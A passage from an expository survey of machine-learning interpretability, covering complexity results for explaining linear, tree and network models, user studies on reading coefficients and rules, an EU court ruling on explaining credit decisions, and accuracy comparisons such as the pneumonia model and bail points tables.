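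Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, went further in October 2026 and argued that networks seem opaque largely because the tools for studying them are poor. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata reinterpreted the fox-and-car unit as a detector of pointed things, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete account of a unit in this way. One relevant measurement comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that a language model's own units are as sparse a basis for describing it as specially learned features. But even if Cammarata is right, the name "pointed things" came from checking what turned the unit on, not from the weights alone.

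### How hard it is to answer questions about each model

An applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, or which facts settled it. For a linear model, a reader can answer both questions by ranking the inputs. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with five yes/no inputs, worth 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 points, and a positive decision at 5 points or more. Suppose the inputs are, in order, a steady job, savings, a recent missed payment, a guarantor and another loan. An applicant with a job, a guarantor and another loan scores 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 and is approved.

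The job helps this applicant most, by 5 points, followed by the clean payment record (3) and the guarantor (2). The lack of savings and the other loan each hurt the applicant by 1 point. To find the smallest change that flips the decision, the reader changes the most helpful facts first. Here, losing the job is enough, because it cuts the score to 1.

The reader can find the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval by fixing facts in the same order and assuming the worst about the rest. The lowest possible score is 1 with the job alone, 4 with the job and a clean record, and 6 with the guarantor added, so these three facts guarantee approval whatever the other two are.

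*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is for a computer, in the worst case, to answer such questions about linear models with a cutoff, tree-like models and networks, all with yes/no inputs. A logistic regression that approves everyone above 50% is a linear model with a cutoff. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

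| Question | Linear model | Tree-like model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs guarantee the decision? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

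For an *NP-complete* question, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, such as a particular change to three inputs. But nobody knows a fast method that always finds one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a *coNP-complete* question, one counterexample quickly proves the answer is no, but a yes may require ruling out every possible counterexample. A *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* question requires finding a set of inputs and also ruling out every counterexample to it. A *#P-complete* question requires counting the solutions, which researchers believe is harder still.

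Ranking fails for networks because an input can help or hurt depending on the others, as stated income does in the gap network. The proofs by Barceló and colleagues use hidden units to compute logical operations. If the inputs are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) means "not x" and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) means "x₁ and x₂". A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and a method that quickly explained every network would also quickly solve logic puzzles that have no known fast solution. Under a further assumption about complexity classes, Barceló and colleagues also proved that, for networks whose weights don't have too many digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

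These worst-case results show that no known fast method works for some networks, but they do not show that this is true of any particular trained network. A network with 20 yes/no inputs has only about a million possible cases, and a laptop could try them all. The results also do not measure how well people understand a model. A regression with thousands of inputs counts as fast in three of the four rows, although it is not simulatable. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to people.

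The last row of the table also looks worse than it is in practice. In the five-input example, fixing only the job and the clean payment record leaves eight ways to fill in the other facts, and seven of them lead to approval. For a larger model, a computer can estimate this share by trying random cases. About 26,500 cases are enough to come within one percentage point with 99% confidence, according to a formula from Subercaseaux and colleagues, and this holds for networks too. Sampling fails when the exact number matters or the share is tiny. If one case in a billion led to approval, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no approvals.

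### When trees, rules and linear models are hard to explain

The table already lists one hard problem for trees, and later work found more for models usually called readable. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, studied trees, ordered rule lists and unordered rule sets. For a tree, a computer can start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. This quickly gives a set from which no input can be removed, although a smaller set may exist. For rule lists and rule sets, even finding a set like this, which is easier than finding the smallest one, is hard in the worst case, including when every rule has only a few conditions.

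Many of the proofs rest on checking whether a model gives everyone the same decision. In a tree, the computer only has to compare the answers at the ends of the branches. With a hundred overlapping rules for refusal, checking whether any applicant could avoid them all may mean searching a vast number of combinations. Ordyniak and colleagues also proved that the difficulty comes from the number of rules. With only a few rules, the methods stay fast even when there are many inputs, so the three-line loan summary poses no problem.

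For linear models, questions about the whole model can be harder than questions about one decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of inputs that settles every decision a model can make, which means finding every input that ever matters. The set can be found quickly for trees, but finding it is coNP-complete for linear models. For trees and networks, this problem is easier than finding the smallest set that settles a single decision.

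In a linear model, a fact can have a nonzero coefficient and still never change a decision. Suppose that three facts are worth 10 points each, a fourth is worth 1, and approval takes 20 points. The fourth fact could matter only if the others added up to exactly 19, but they can only add up to 0, 10, 20 or 30. With dozens of facts worth irregular numbers of points, checking whether some combination adds up to a total at which a given fact matters can require a long search. The problem disappears if the model reports probabilities instead of decisions, because every nonzero coefficient then changes the output.

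A combination of readable models can also be hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that vote on each decision. Combining just two linear models is enough to make all the questions in the table hard to answer, whereas with a small number of trees, many of the questions can still be answered quickly. The gap network suggests why two linear models are enough. Each of its hidden units is a linear formula with negative values set to zero, and two such units are enough to make the effect of an input change sign.

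Linear models are somewhat less difficult to explain if the reader accepts a set of facts that almost always leads to the decision. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 inputs, where one is worth 1,000 points and the others are worth 1 point each. A positive decision requires 1,250 points. For someone who has all 1,000 inputs, it takes 251 facts to guarantee that decision, namely the 1,000-point input and 250 of the others. But the 1,000-point input alone is enough in more than 99.9999% of random cases.

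Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of inputs that almost always settles the decision, if the user allows a little leeway in how often it must do so. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do the same for trees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that, for trees, finding a set from which no input can be removed is fast when the guarantee must be absolute, but NP-hard when it need only be probable. The percentages also depend on how the random cases are drawn. Subercaseaux and colleagues set each remaining input as if by a coin toss, but facts about real applicants are often correlated, so a bank would get different figures from its own files.

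## Experiments on how well people use coefficients and rules

People often can't work out how one more missed payment affects a particular applicant under a logistic regression, even with the coefficients in front of them, though a computer can do it quickly. Dervovic and colleagues illustrate why with a model that gives Alice a 10% risk of a bad outcome and Bob a 25% risk, and classes anyone at 50% or more as high-risk. Both learn that one input has a coefficient of 1.61 and want to know what happens if that input rises by one unit.

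They have to convert the coefficient into an odds multiplier of about 5, apply it to Alice's and Bob's odds, and convert the results back into probabilities. Alice's risk rises to 35.7% and Bob's to 62.5%, so only Bob becomes high-risk.

### A linearised alternative

Dervovic and colleagues propose converting a trained logistic regression into a formula that adds up probabilities directly:

risk = ½ + (β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)/5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

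The β's are the original coefficients. The formula replaces the S-shaped logistic curve with three straight pieces. The middle piece rises from 0 to 1 as the log-odds go from −2.6 to 2.6, and the outer two are flat. This curve has the smallest squared error of any made of three straight pieces. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk. Adding this to the original risks takes Alice to 41% and Bob to 56%, and again only Bob becomes high-risk.

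The loan formula becomes 0.308 + 0.154·I − 0.289·M. It gives the applicant with an income of $30,000 and one missed payment a 48% chance of approval, close to the original 47.5%. For an applicant with an income of $60,000 and no missed payments, the sum is 1.23, which the formula caps at 1. A missed payment lowers this applicant's chance by only about 6 points instead of 29, so even a linearised coefficient doesn't have the same effect on everyone.

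Dervovic and colleagues tested whether the change helps by sending a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their employer, the bank JPMorgan. They analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the practice questions and answered enough of the test. Each of the six test questions gave the coefficients of a two-input logistic regression and its linearised version, with each model's output for one case. Respondents had to say which way each output would move after a change to one input, and by roughly how much (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know").

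Respondents' success rate in working out the size of the change was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the linearised model than with the logistic model (95% confidence interval). With the logistic model, "don't know" was the most common answer and correct answers were the least common. The gap was only 3 to 16 points for the direction of the change, because the sign of the coefficient shows the direction in both models. Thirteen respondents found the linearised model easier to use and one preferred the logistic model, but the most common answer was "neither".

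The questionnaire did not tell respondents what kind of models they were looking at, so someone who knew how to convert coefficients into odds had no particular reason to do so. The result therefore shows only that a list of coefficients isn't enough by itself, and practitioners may still be able to do the arithmetic. The sample was also small and came from one bank. Loan applicants would probably find the task harder than people who work with AI.

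Linearising barely reduced the AUC on the credit and bankruptcy datasets that Dervovic and colleagues tried. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one. It was unchanged to three decimal places for logistic regression and fell by 0.003 for two more flexible models. The logistic regression result makes sense because linearising keeps the cases in the same order, apart from ties at 0 and 1.

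The probabilities themselves are distorted more. Any original risk below about 7% becomes 0, and any above 93% becomes 1. On data from the lender Lending Club, about 80% of the more flexible models' predictions became 0 or 1. A bank that sets interest rates by risk could not use such a formula to tell a 1% risk from a 6% one.

### Seeing the coefficients and noticing mistakes

Linear regression avoids log-odds altogether, so it allows a cleaner test of whether seeing coefficients helps people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The researchers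 varied only whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. The two-input model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, split into these four groups and a fifth that had no model. For each apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

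People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. The reported test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other three groups that had a model. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. People who saw the two-input formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had the eight-input model without coefficients, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions (p = 0.5). Following the model would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

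The third experiment checked this with another measure, *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice they receive. Someone who guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. Again the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.2).

Seeing the coefficients also made it harder for people to correct a serious mistake by the model. The last apartment in the first experiment was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom without adjusting for the odd combination. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, closer to typical American ones,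 gave the same result.

In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients strayed slightly further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, where the model was reliable, than people who did not see them (p = 0.016). They also followed the model more closely where it was wrong. The difference on ordinary apartments was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.07).

The problem seems fixable. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they learned there was a model, and those who later saw coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices, but with it the difference was no longer significant.

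Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distract people from the apartment itself, but two coefficients and a constant are not much information to overload someone with. In the first two experiments, having just guessed the model's prediction may also have pulled people's own estimates towards it. People may also accept a price more readily when they can see how it was calculated, which would fit most of these results.

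When the researchers saw from the coefficients that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, they knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. Reading the coefficients can therefore help someone look for a model's weaknesses in advance, even if it doesn't help someone judge a single case. All four experiments used the same kind of price model and tested members of the public, so the results could differ for specialists or for yes/no decisions.

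### Comparing rules, tables and coefficients

People can also read the same rules more or less easily depending on the layout. The loan officer's rule summary, for example, can be written as a decision table:

| Missed payments | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | below $30,000 | refuse |
| 0 or 1 | $30,000 or more | approve |
| 2 or more | any | refuse |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in a weighted sum. People answered questions more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables, which they also found easiest to use.

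Earlier studies that directly compared rules with coefficients produced conflicting results. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a larger experiment. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six inputs for each task. They then fitted a decision tree and a logistic regression to each network as surrogates. Some of the 340 online participants saw the tree, some saw the coefficients, and some saw a mixture of the two.

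In the first part, participants predicted the network's classification, sometimes with the surrogate in view and sometimes from memory. In the second, they had to change one input so that the network's classification flipped. The table gives the clearest differences between the tree and the coefficients:

| Task | Decision tree | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict wine quality from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
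| Predict mushroom type with the surrogate in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Flip the wine classification | 26.8% | 43.6% |

The tree helped most when people could look at it. When they had to rely on memory, their success rate fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People who had learned from coefficients did about as well whether or not they could look at them.

Interviews with 24 students suggest a reason. Some students given coefficients did rough multiplications, but others just remembered which way each input pushed the answer. Those given a tree had to remember the order of the questions and the cut-off at each one. As in the bank survey, the direction of an effect seems easier to use than its exact size. The log-odds problem did not arise because participants only had to judge whether a total was above or below zero.

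The choice of data also mattered. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that the mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships, which suit a tree better, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine one. The low scores for flipping a classification reflect mismatches between the surrogates and the network as well as poor understanding. Both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, so a person could cross a cut-off in the tree as intended and still not change the network's answer. Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension check and did not take part, so the results describe only people who could already read the displays.

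Someone who can predict a system's decisions may still be unable to explain them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI system's decisions about time series and then described the rule they thought it followed. The researchers varied how correct the accompanying explanations were. Fourteen people identified the rule when the explanations were 100% correct, 17 when they were 85% correct, 4 at 70% and 2 at 55%. Even in the first two groups, people who predicted well did not always identify the rule, perhaps partly because patterns in unfamiliar data are hard to put into words. This would matter to a regulator, who has to state what a system is doing as well as predict it.

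People's preferences are an even weaker guide to which description to use. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that predicts loan defaults and reduced it to seven inputs. They then simplified it in three ways:

- a *directional rule*, which keeps only whether each input raises or lowers the risk;
- a *scorecard*, which gives between one and five points for each warning sign;
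- a *tally*, which counts the warning signs.

They did the same for a fraud model and showed the results to 36 people. Whichever form they saw, people correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of their answers. The 14 respondents from finance and risk chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments and one of the point-based forms in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and a point-based form in 72%.

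The respondents did not know how well each form worked. On the loan data, the point-based forms that the AI researchers preferred were by far the worst:

| Form | Finding defaults (guessing scores 0.10, perfect is 1) | Agreement with the full equation's ranking (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-input equation | 0.885 | 0.85 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.57 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.21 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.20 |

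Lumadjeng and colleagues split every measurement at its median instead of searching for the best cut-off, so a carefully designed scorecard could do better. The difference in preference between the professions is also uncertain, because the groups had only 14 and 20 people. But a bank could not have learned from the respondents' answers that the scorecard ranked borrowers so differently from the original equation.

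### What a person refused credit must be told

In European law, an explanation of an automated decision has to help the affected person contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

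An Austrian court ruled that this information was insufficient. A court-appointed expert later recommended that the company disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. With this, CK could in principle have recalculated her score.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people subject to such decisions have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough to meet this requirement. However, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand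 and challenge the decision.

A company can't avoid this duty just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

The judgment does not define a "complex" formula, so it is unclear whether three numbers such as −1, 0.8 and −1.5 would be acceptable. The bank survey suggests that many applicants would struggle even with these. A lender that uses this regression can do the calculation for them. It could tell the refused applicant with an income of $30,000 and one missed payment that they would have been approved with an income above $31,250 or with no missed payments. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to find such a change themselves, the participants succeeded in fewer than half of the wine trials.

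If the lender decides with a neural network and uses the regression only as a surrogate, this advice could be wrong. The applicant might earn the extra $1,250 and be refused again. Because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", the lender has reason to enter the changed income into the network itself before telling the applicant that it would have changed the decision.

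## Comparisons of accuracy across datasets

A lender can avoid this problem by using the regression itself to make the decisions. The explanation then always matches the procedure, but if the network would have predicted repayment better, the lender will make more bad loans. In many fields, researchers have measured how much accuracy is lost by using readable models, and one of the best-known cases comes from medicine.

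### The pneumonia project

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models for identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They trained the models on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others, about a tenth of whom died. They used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died. Whether they picked the safest 10% of patients or the safest 60%, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that a study would need about 450,000 patients on average to reliably tell logistic regression apart from one of the other models.

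The models differed far more in size:

| Model | Patient facts used | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest logistic regression | 9 | 10 numbers |
| If-then rules (average of six sets) | 41 | 204 rules with 475 conditions |
| Neural network | 46 | about 600 weights |
| Nearest neighbours | 46 | 620,362 numbers |

The last model stores the whole training set and estimates a patient's risk from the share of the 400 most similar patients who died.

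In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) compare the models by a different measure, the AUC. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. This means that, given a random patient who died and a random survivor, the regression ranked the survivor as riskier 23% of the time and the network 14%. On the dataset of 14,199 patients that Cooper and colleagues used, the network's lead was only about 0.02. That lead is compatible with nearly equal error rates in the 1997 comparison, because the AUC measures how a model ranks all patients and the 1997 comparison included only those a model rated safest.

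Despite the network's lead in accuracy, the team decided it was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead, because of a rule that the rule learner had produced from one of the datasets. According to this rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a program that used this rule to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

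Nobody could have corrected the mistake from the records, because everyone in them had been in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had warned about this in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, which described the project's rule learner. They wrote that any model trained on such data assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home.

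The regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could find the asthma coefficient and change it from negative to zero or to a positive number. The team assumed the network had learned it too. Caruana and colleagues say the network could also have been repaired, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried because they couldn't see what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home.

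This repair is incomplete. Asthma patients who stay at home are at higher risk, so the coefficient should be positive rather than zero, and a doctor has to supply the number because the data do not contain it. Removing asthma from the inputs and refitting the regression might not help much either, because the inputs also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, whose coefficients could take over part of the effect.

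The rules also missed some of what the other models had learned. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that a newer model trained on the pneumonia data also associated chest pain and heart disease with lower risk. The 1990s rules included neither pattern, although the researchers now believe the network had learned both. So a team that had read every rule and deleted the one about asthma could have wrongly assumed that the network had no other problems.

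Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, later tested 11 models on another 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. A neural network was best at predicting death and severe complications. They argued that even small gains in accuracy matter for a disease this common and expensive. The United States had about 4.1 million cases a year, so reducing wrong decisions by one percentage point would affect 41,000 people. Choosing a less accurate model also harms patients, although the harm is harder to see than a dangerous rule.

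### Additive models

The newer model was an *additive model*, which adds up one contribution per input on the log-odds scale, as logistic regression does, but lets each contribution follow a curve instead of a straight line. In the pneumonia model, being under 50 lowers the log-odds of death by about 0.27, whatever the exact age. The contribution of age reaches zero at about 70 and rises to 0.35 at 86. A single coefficient would add the same amount for every year of age. Caruana and colleagues also allowed ten contributions that each depend on two inputs, such as age and cancer, and displayed them as heat maps.

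They compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

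On the pneumonia data, the readable additive models scored higher than random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many small models and are hard to read. The table has no neural network, but one that scored 0.02 higher than logistic regression would be at about 0.86, roughly level with the best additive model.

Most of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression there seems to come from the curves. Medical experts had divided inputs such as age into ranges by hand for the regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of the gap between the two models.

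The pneumonia model has 56 curves and heat maps, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. That model is readable in the same limited sense as a logistic regression with thousands of inputs.

### The cost of readability on 90 datasets

Two hospital datasets are too few to establish how often readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. A 2022 benchmark compared the two kinds on 90 datasets, all of them tables with a yes/no outcome. The readable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven elements each, a limit based on how much people can hold in short-term memory. The opaque models were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries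 between the classes), and trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements.

The benchmark defines the *cost of comprehensibility* as the gap between the scores of the best opaque model and the best readable model on a dataset, divided by the higher score. It measures performance mainly by the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. If the best opaque model scores 0.90 and the best readable one 0.855, the cost is 0.045/0.90, or 5%.

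The best opaque model was more accurate than the readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. The difference was small on most datasets, but on a few the opaque model was far more accurate, and on a few others the readable model was. The average difference is therefore a poor guide to what to expect on a new dataset. The opaque model's advantage tended to be larger where no straight boundary could separate the two classes, and smaller where much of the data was irrelevant to the outcome, because irrelevant data hurt the opaque models more than the readable ones.

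The benchmark also included a test of whether surrogates could reduce the accuracy lost by using a readable model. For each dataset, the researchers replaced the true outcomes in the training data with the predictions of the best opaque model, then trained small readable models on those predictions. The opaque model may filter out noise, leaving the readable model a cleaner pattern to learn. On average, the surrogates predicted the true outcomes slightly better than readable models trained on the outcomes directly (p = 0.003). The improvement was clear on the datasets where an opaque model had been the most accurate, but was not statistically significant on the rest.

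Eshbaugh found the opposite with insurance costs, where the surrogate predicted worse than a linear model trained directly. The benchmark's result may be partly due to its design. The researchers chose the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which favours the kind with more candidates because each one is another chance to score well by luck. They tried five types of surrogate but only three types of directly trained readable model. Someone who wants an accurate readable model can easily train both kinds and compare them on fresh data, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain from the surrogate.

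The limit of seven elements is also so strict that the pneumonia model, with its 56 curves and heat maps, would not have counted as readable. The benchmark included no additive models apart from logistic regression. Its networks were small, and it predates most of the large pretrained networks for tabular data. The 69% figure therefore comes from comparing very small readable models with the standard opaque methods of the time.

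### Text reviews and random forests

For text, the trade-off seems more regular but still not absolute. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compared several readable and opaque models on inferring customers' ratings from their written reviews, and scored each model's interpretability numerically. Performance generally rose as interpretability fell, but in some cases a readable model was the better choice.

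The choice of a readable model to describe an opaque one, rather than replace it, depends on what the description is for. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of summarising a random forest on 67 real datasets and 11 simulated ones. Some methods fit a new tree or a linear model to the forest's predictions. Others extract a short list of rules from the forest, pick its most typical tree, or build a new tree that resembles the forest's trees as closely as possible.

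No method was best at everything. For numerical outcomes, a tree with a small linear model at the end of each branch performed best overall, though a plain linear model gave a simpler overall picture where it predicted about as well. For classification, the rule-extraction method inTrees did best overall on the real datasets. But in the simulated classification tasks, the method that selects the most typical tree came closest to using the same inputs as the forest. That tree can be deep, and some of its branches may depend on irrelevant inputs.

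Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching a forest's predictions is not enough to explain it. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS had the same weakness. An analyst can use the surrogate with the highest fidelity to predict a forest's output, but needs a separate check to learn which inputs the forest relies on.

### Turning coefficients into a points table

Readable models can also differ a lot in how easy they are to use, even when all of them are based on coefficients. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a recipe called *select-regress-and-round*, which turns a logistic regression into a table of whole-number points:

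1. Select a few inputs, by repeatedly adding the one that improves the fit most.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those inputs, with a penalty for large coefficients.
3. Rescale the coefficients so that the largest has a chosen size, such as 3 or 10, and round each to the nearest whole number.

The loan regression already has only two inputs, with coefficients of 0.8 and −1.5. To limit the points to 3, an analyst multiplies both coefficients by 2 to get 1.6 and −3, then rounds them to 2 and −3. The regression approves anyone for whom 0.8·I − 1.5·M is above 1, so the rounded version approves anyone for whom 2·I − 3·M is above 2.

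Rounding changes the relative weights of the inputs, so one missed payment now offsets $15,000 of income instead of $18,750. The applicant with an income of $30,000 and one missed payment now scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the points table approves someone whom the regression narrowly refused. With a limit of 10, the points would be 5 and −10, one missed payment would offset $20,000, and the applicant would be refused again.

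Jung and colleagues tried their approach on 165,000 cases of non-violent offences in a large American city. In each case, a judge had either released the defendant until trial or set bail. They chose the inputs themselves, a defendant's age and number of earlier missed court dates, because both are well known to predict missed court dates:

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
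| 18–20 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | one | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | four or more | 10 |

A judge could, for example, release everyone with 10 points or fewer. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 8 and would be released, while a 22-year-old with the same record scores 12 and would have to post bail.

Jung and colleagues compared this table with a random forest that used 64 facts about the defendant and the charges. At any release rate, the two led to almost the same estimated rate of missed court dates. With the 10-point limit, judges would release 84% of defendants instead of the actual 69%, and the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%.

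These are partly estimates, because nobody knows what a defendant would have done under a decision that the judge didn't make. Jung and colleagues estimated those outcomes with a statistical model, which could be wrong if judges reacted to something missing from the records. To test this, they assumed that a hidden trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of a missed court date. The estimated share of missed dates typically moved by half a percentage point, and by about one point with tripled odds. Larger hidden differences would matter more, but they would probably affect the estimates for the points table and the forest in similar ways.

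The table predicts whether defendants will come to court, so it does not describe how the judges decide. The judges released about half of the young defendants who had missed four or more court dates, roughly the same share as among older defendants who had missed only one. To build a surrogate for the judges, an analyst could follow the same three steps with the judges' decisions as the outcome.

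On 22 other datasets, the recipe did less well against random forests. The tables, which used at most five inputs and points between −3 and 3, had an average AUC of 0.87, about the same as logistic regressions that used every input. The random forests averaged 0.92. Jung and colleagues consider this gap smaller than one might have expected, but the tables put 13% of pairs in the wrong order and the forests 8%. The researchers included only tasks that a person could plausibly learn to do from the given inputs, which ruled out image recognition, for example.

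Rounding itself seems to reduce accuracy very little. With up to ten inputs, limiting the points to 3 lowered the average AUC by less than 0.01. Jung and colleagues also compared their recipe with a method that searches for the best whole-number points. That method could run for up to six hours per model, and both methods classified 86% of cases correctly on average.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that the full model's scores follow a bell curve within each class, with the same spread in both, and that simplifying the model adds random errors to the scores. If γ is the variance of these errors divided by the variance of the scores within a class, then:

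simplified AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(full AUC)/√(1 + γ))

Here Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If the AUC starts at 0.90, errors with a tenth of the scores' variance reduce it to 0.89, and errors with a quarter of the variance reduce it to 0.87. The drops are small because most pairs of cases are far enough apart that small errors don't change their order. But errors with as much variance as the scores reduce the AUC to 0.82, so a points table that leaves out an important input can still be much less accurate.

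### Does a readable model usually exist?

Rudin objects to opaque models and holds that in most real applications a readable model can match or beat an opaque one with enough work, according to *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023).

One of Rudin's reasons is that any real pattern that helps an opaque model could also help a readable one, once an analyst has found it and turned it into an input. In the example of the bank that compares stated and recorded income, a regression on the two incomes can't reproduce a network that computes the absolute difference between them. But if the analyst adds that difference as an input, the regression can reproduce the network with a single coefficient.

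The other reason is the *Rashomon set* argument, named after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type that fit the data almost as well as the best one. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible models is simple and that good models are a random sample of all models. A Rashomon set of 100 models then has about a 10% chance of including a simple one, and a set of 5,000 has a 99% chance. (The same idea implies that several different surrogates may fit one magistrate's record equally well.)

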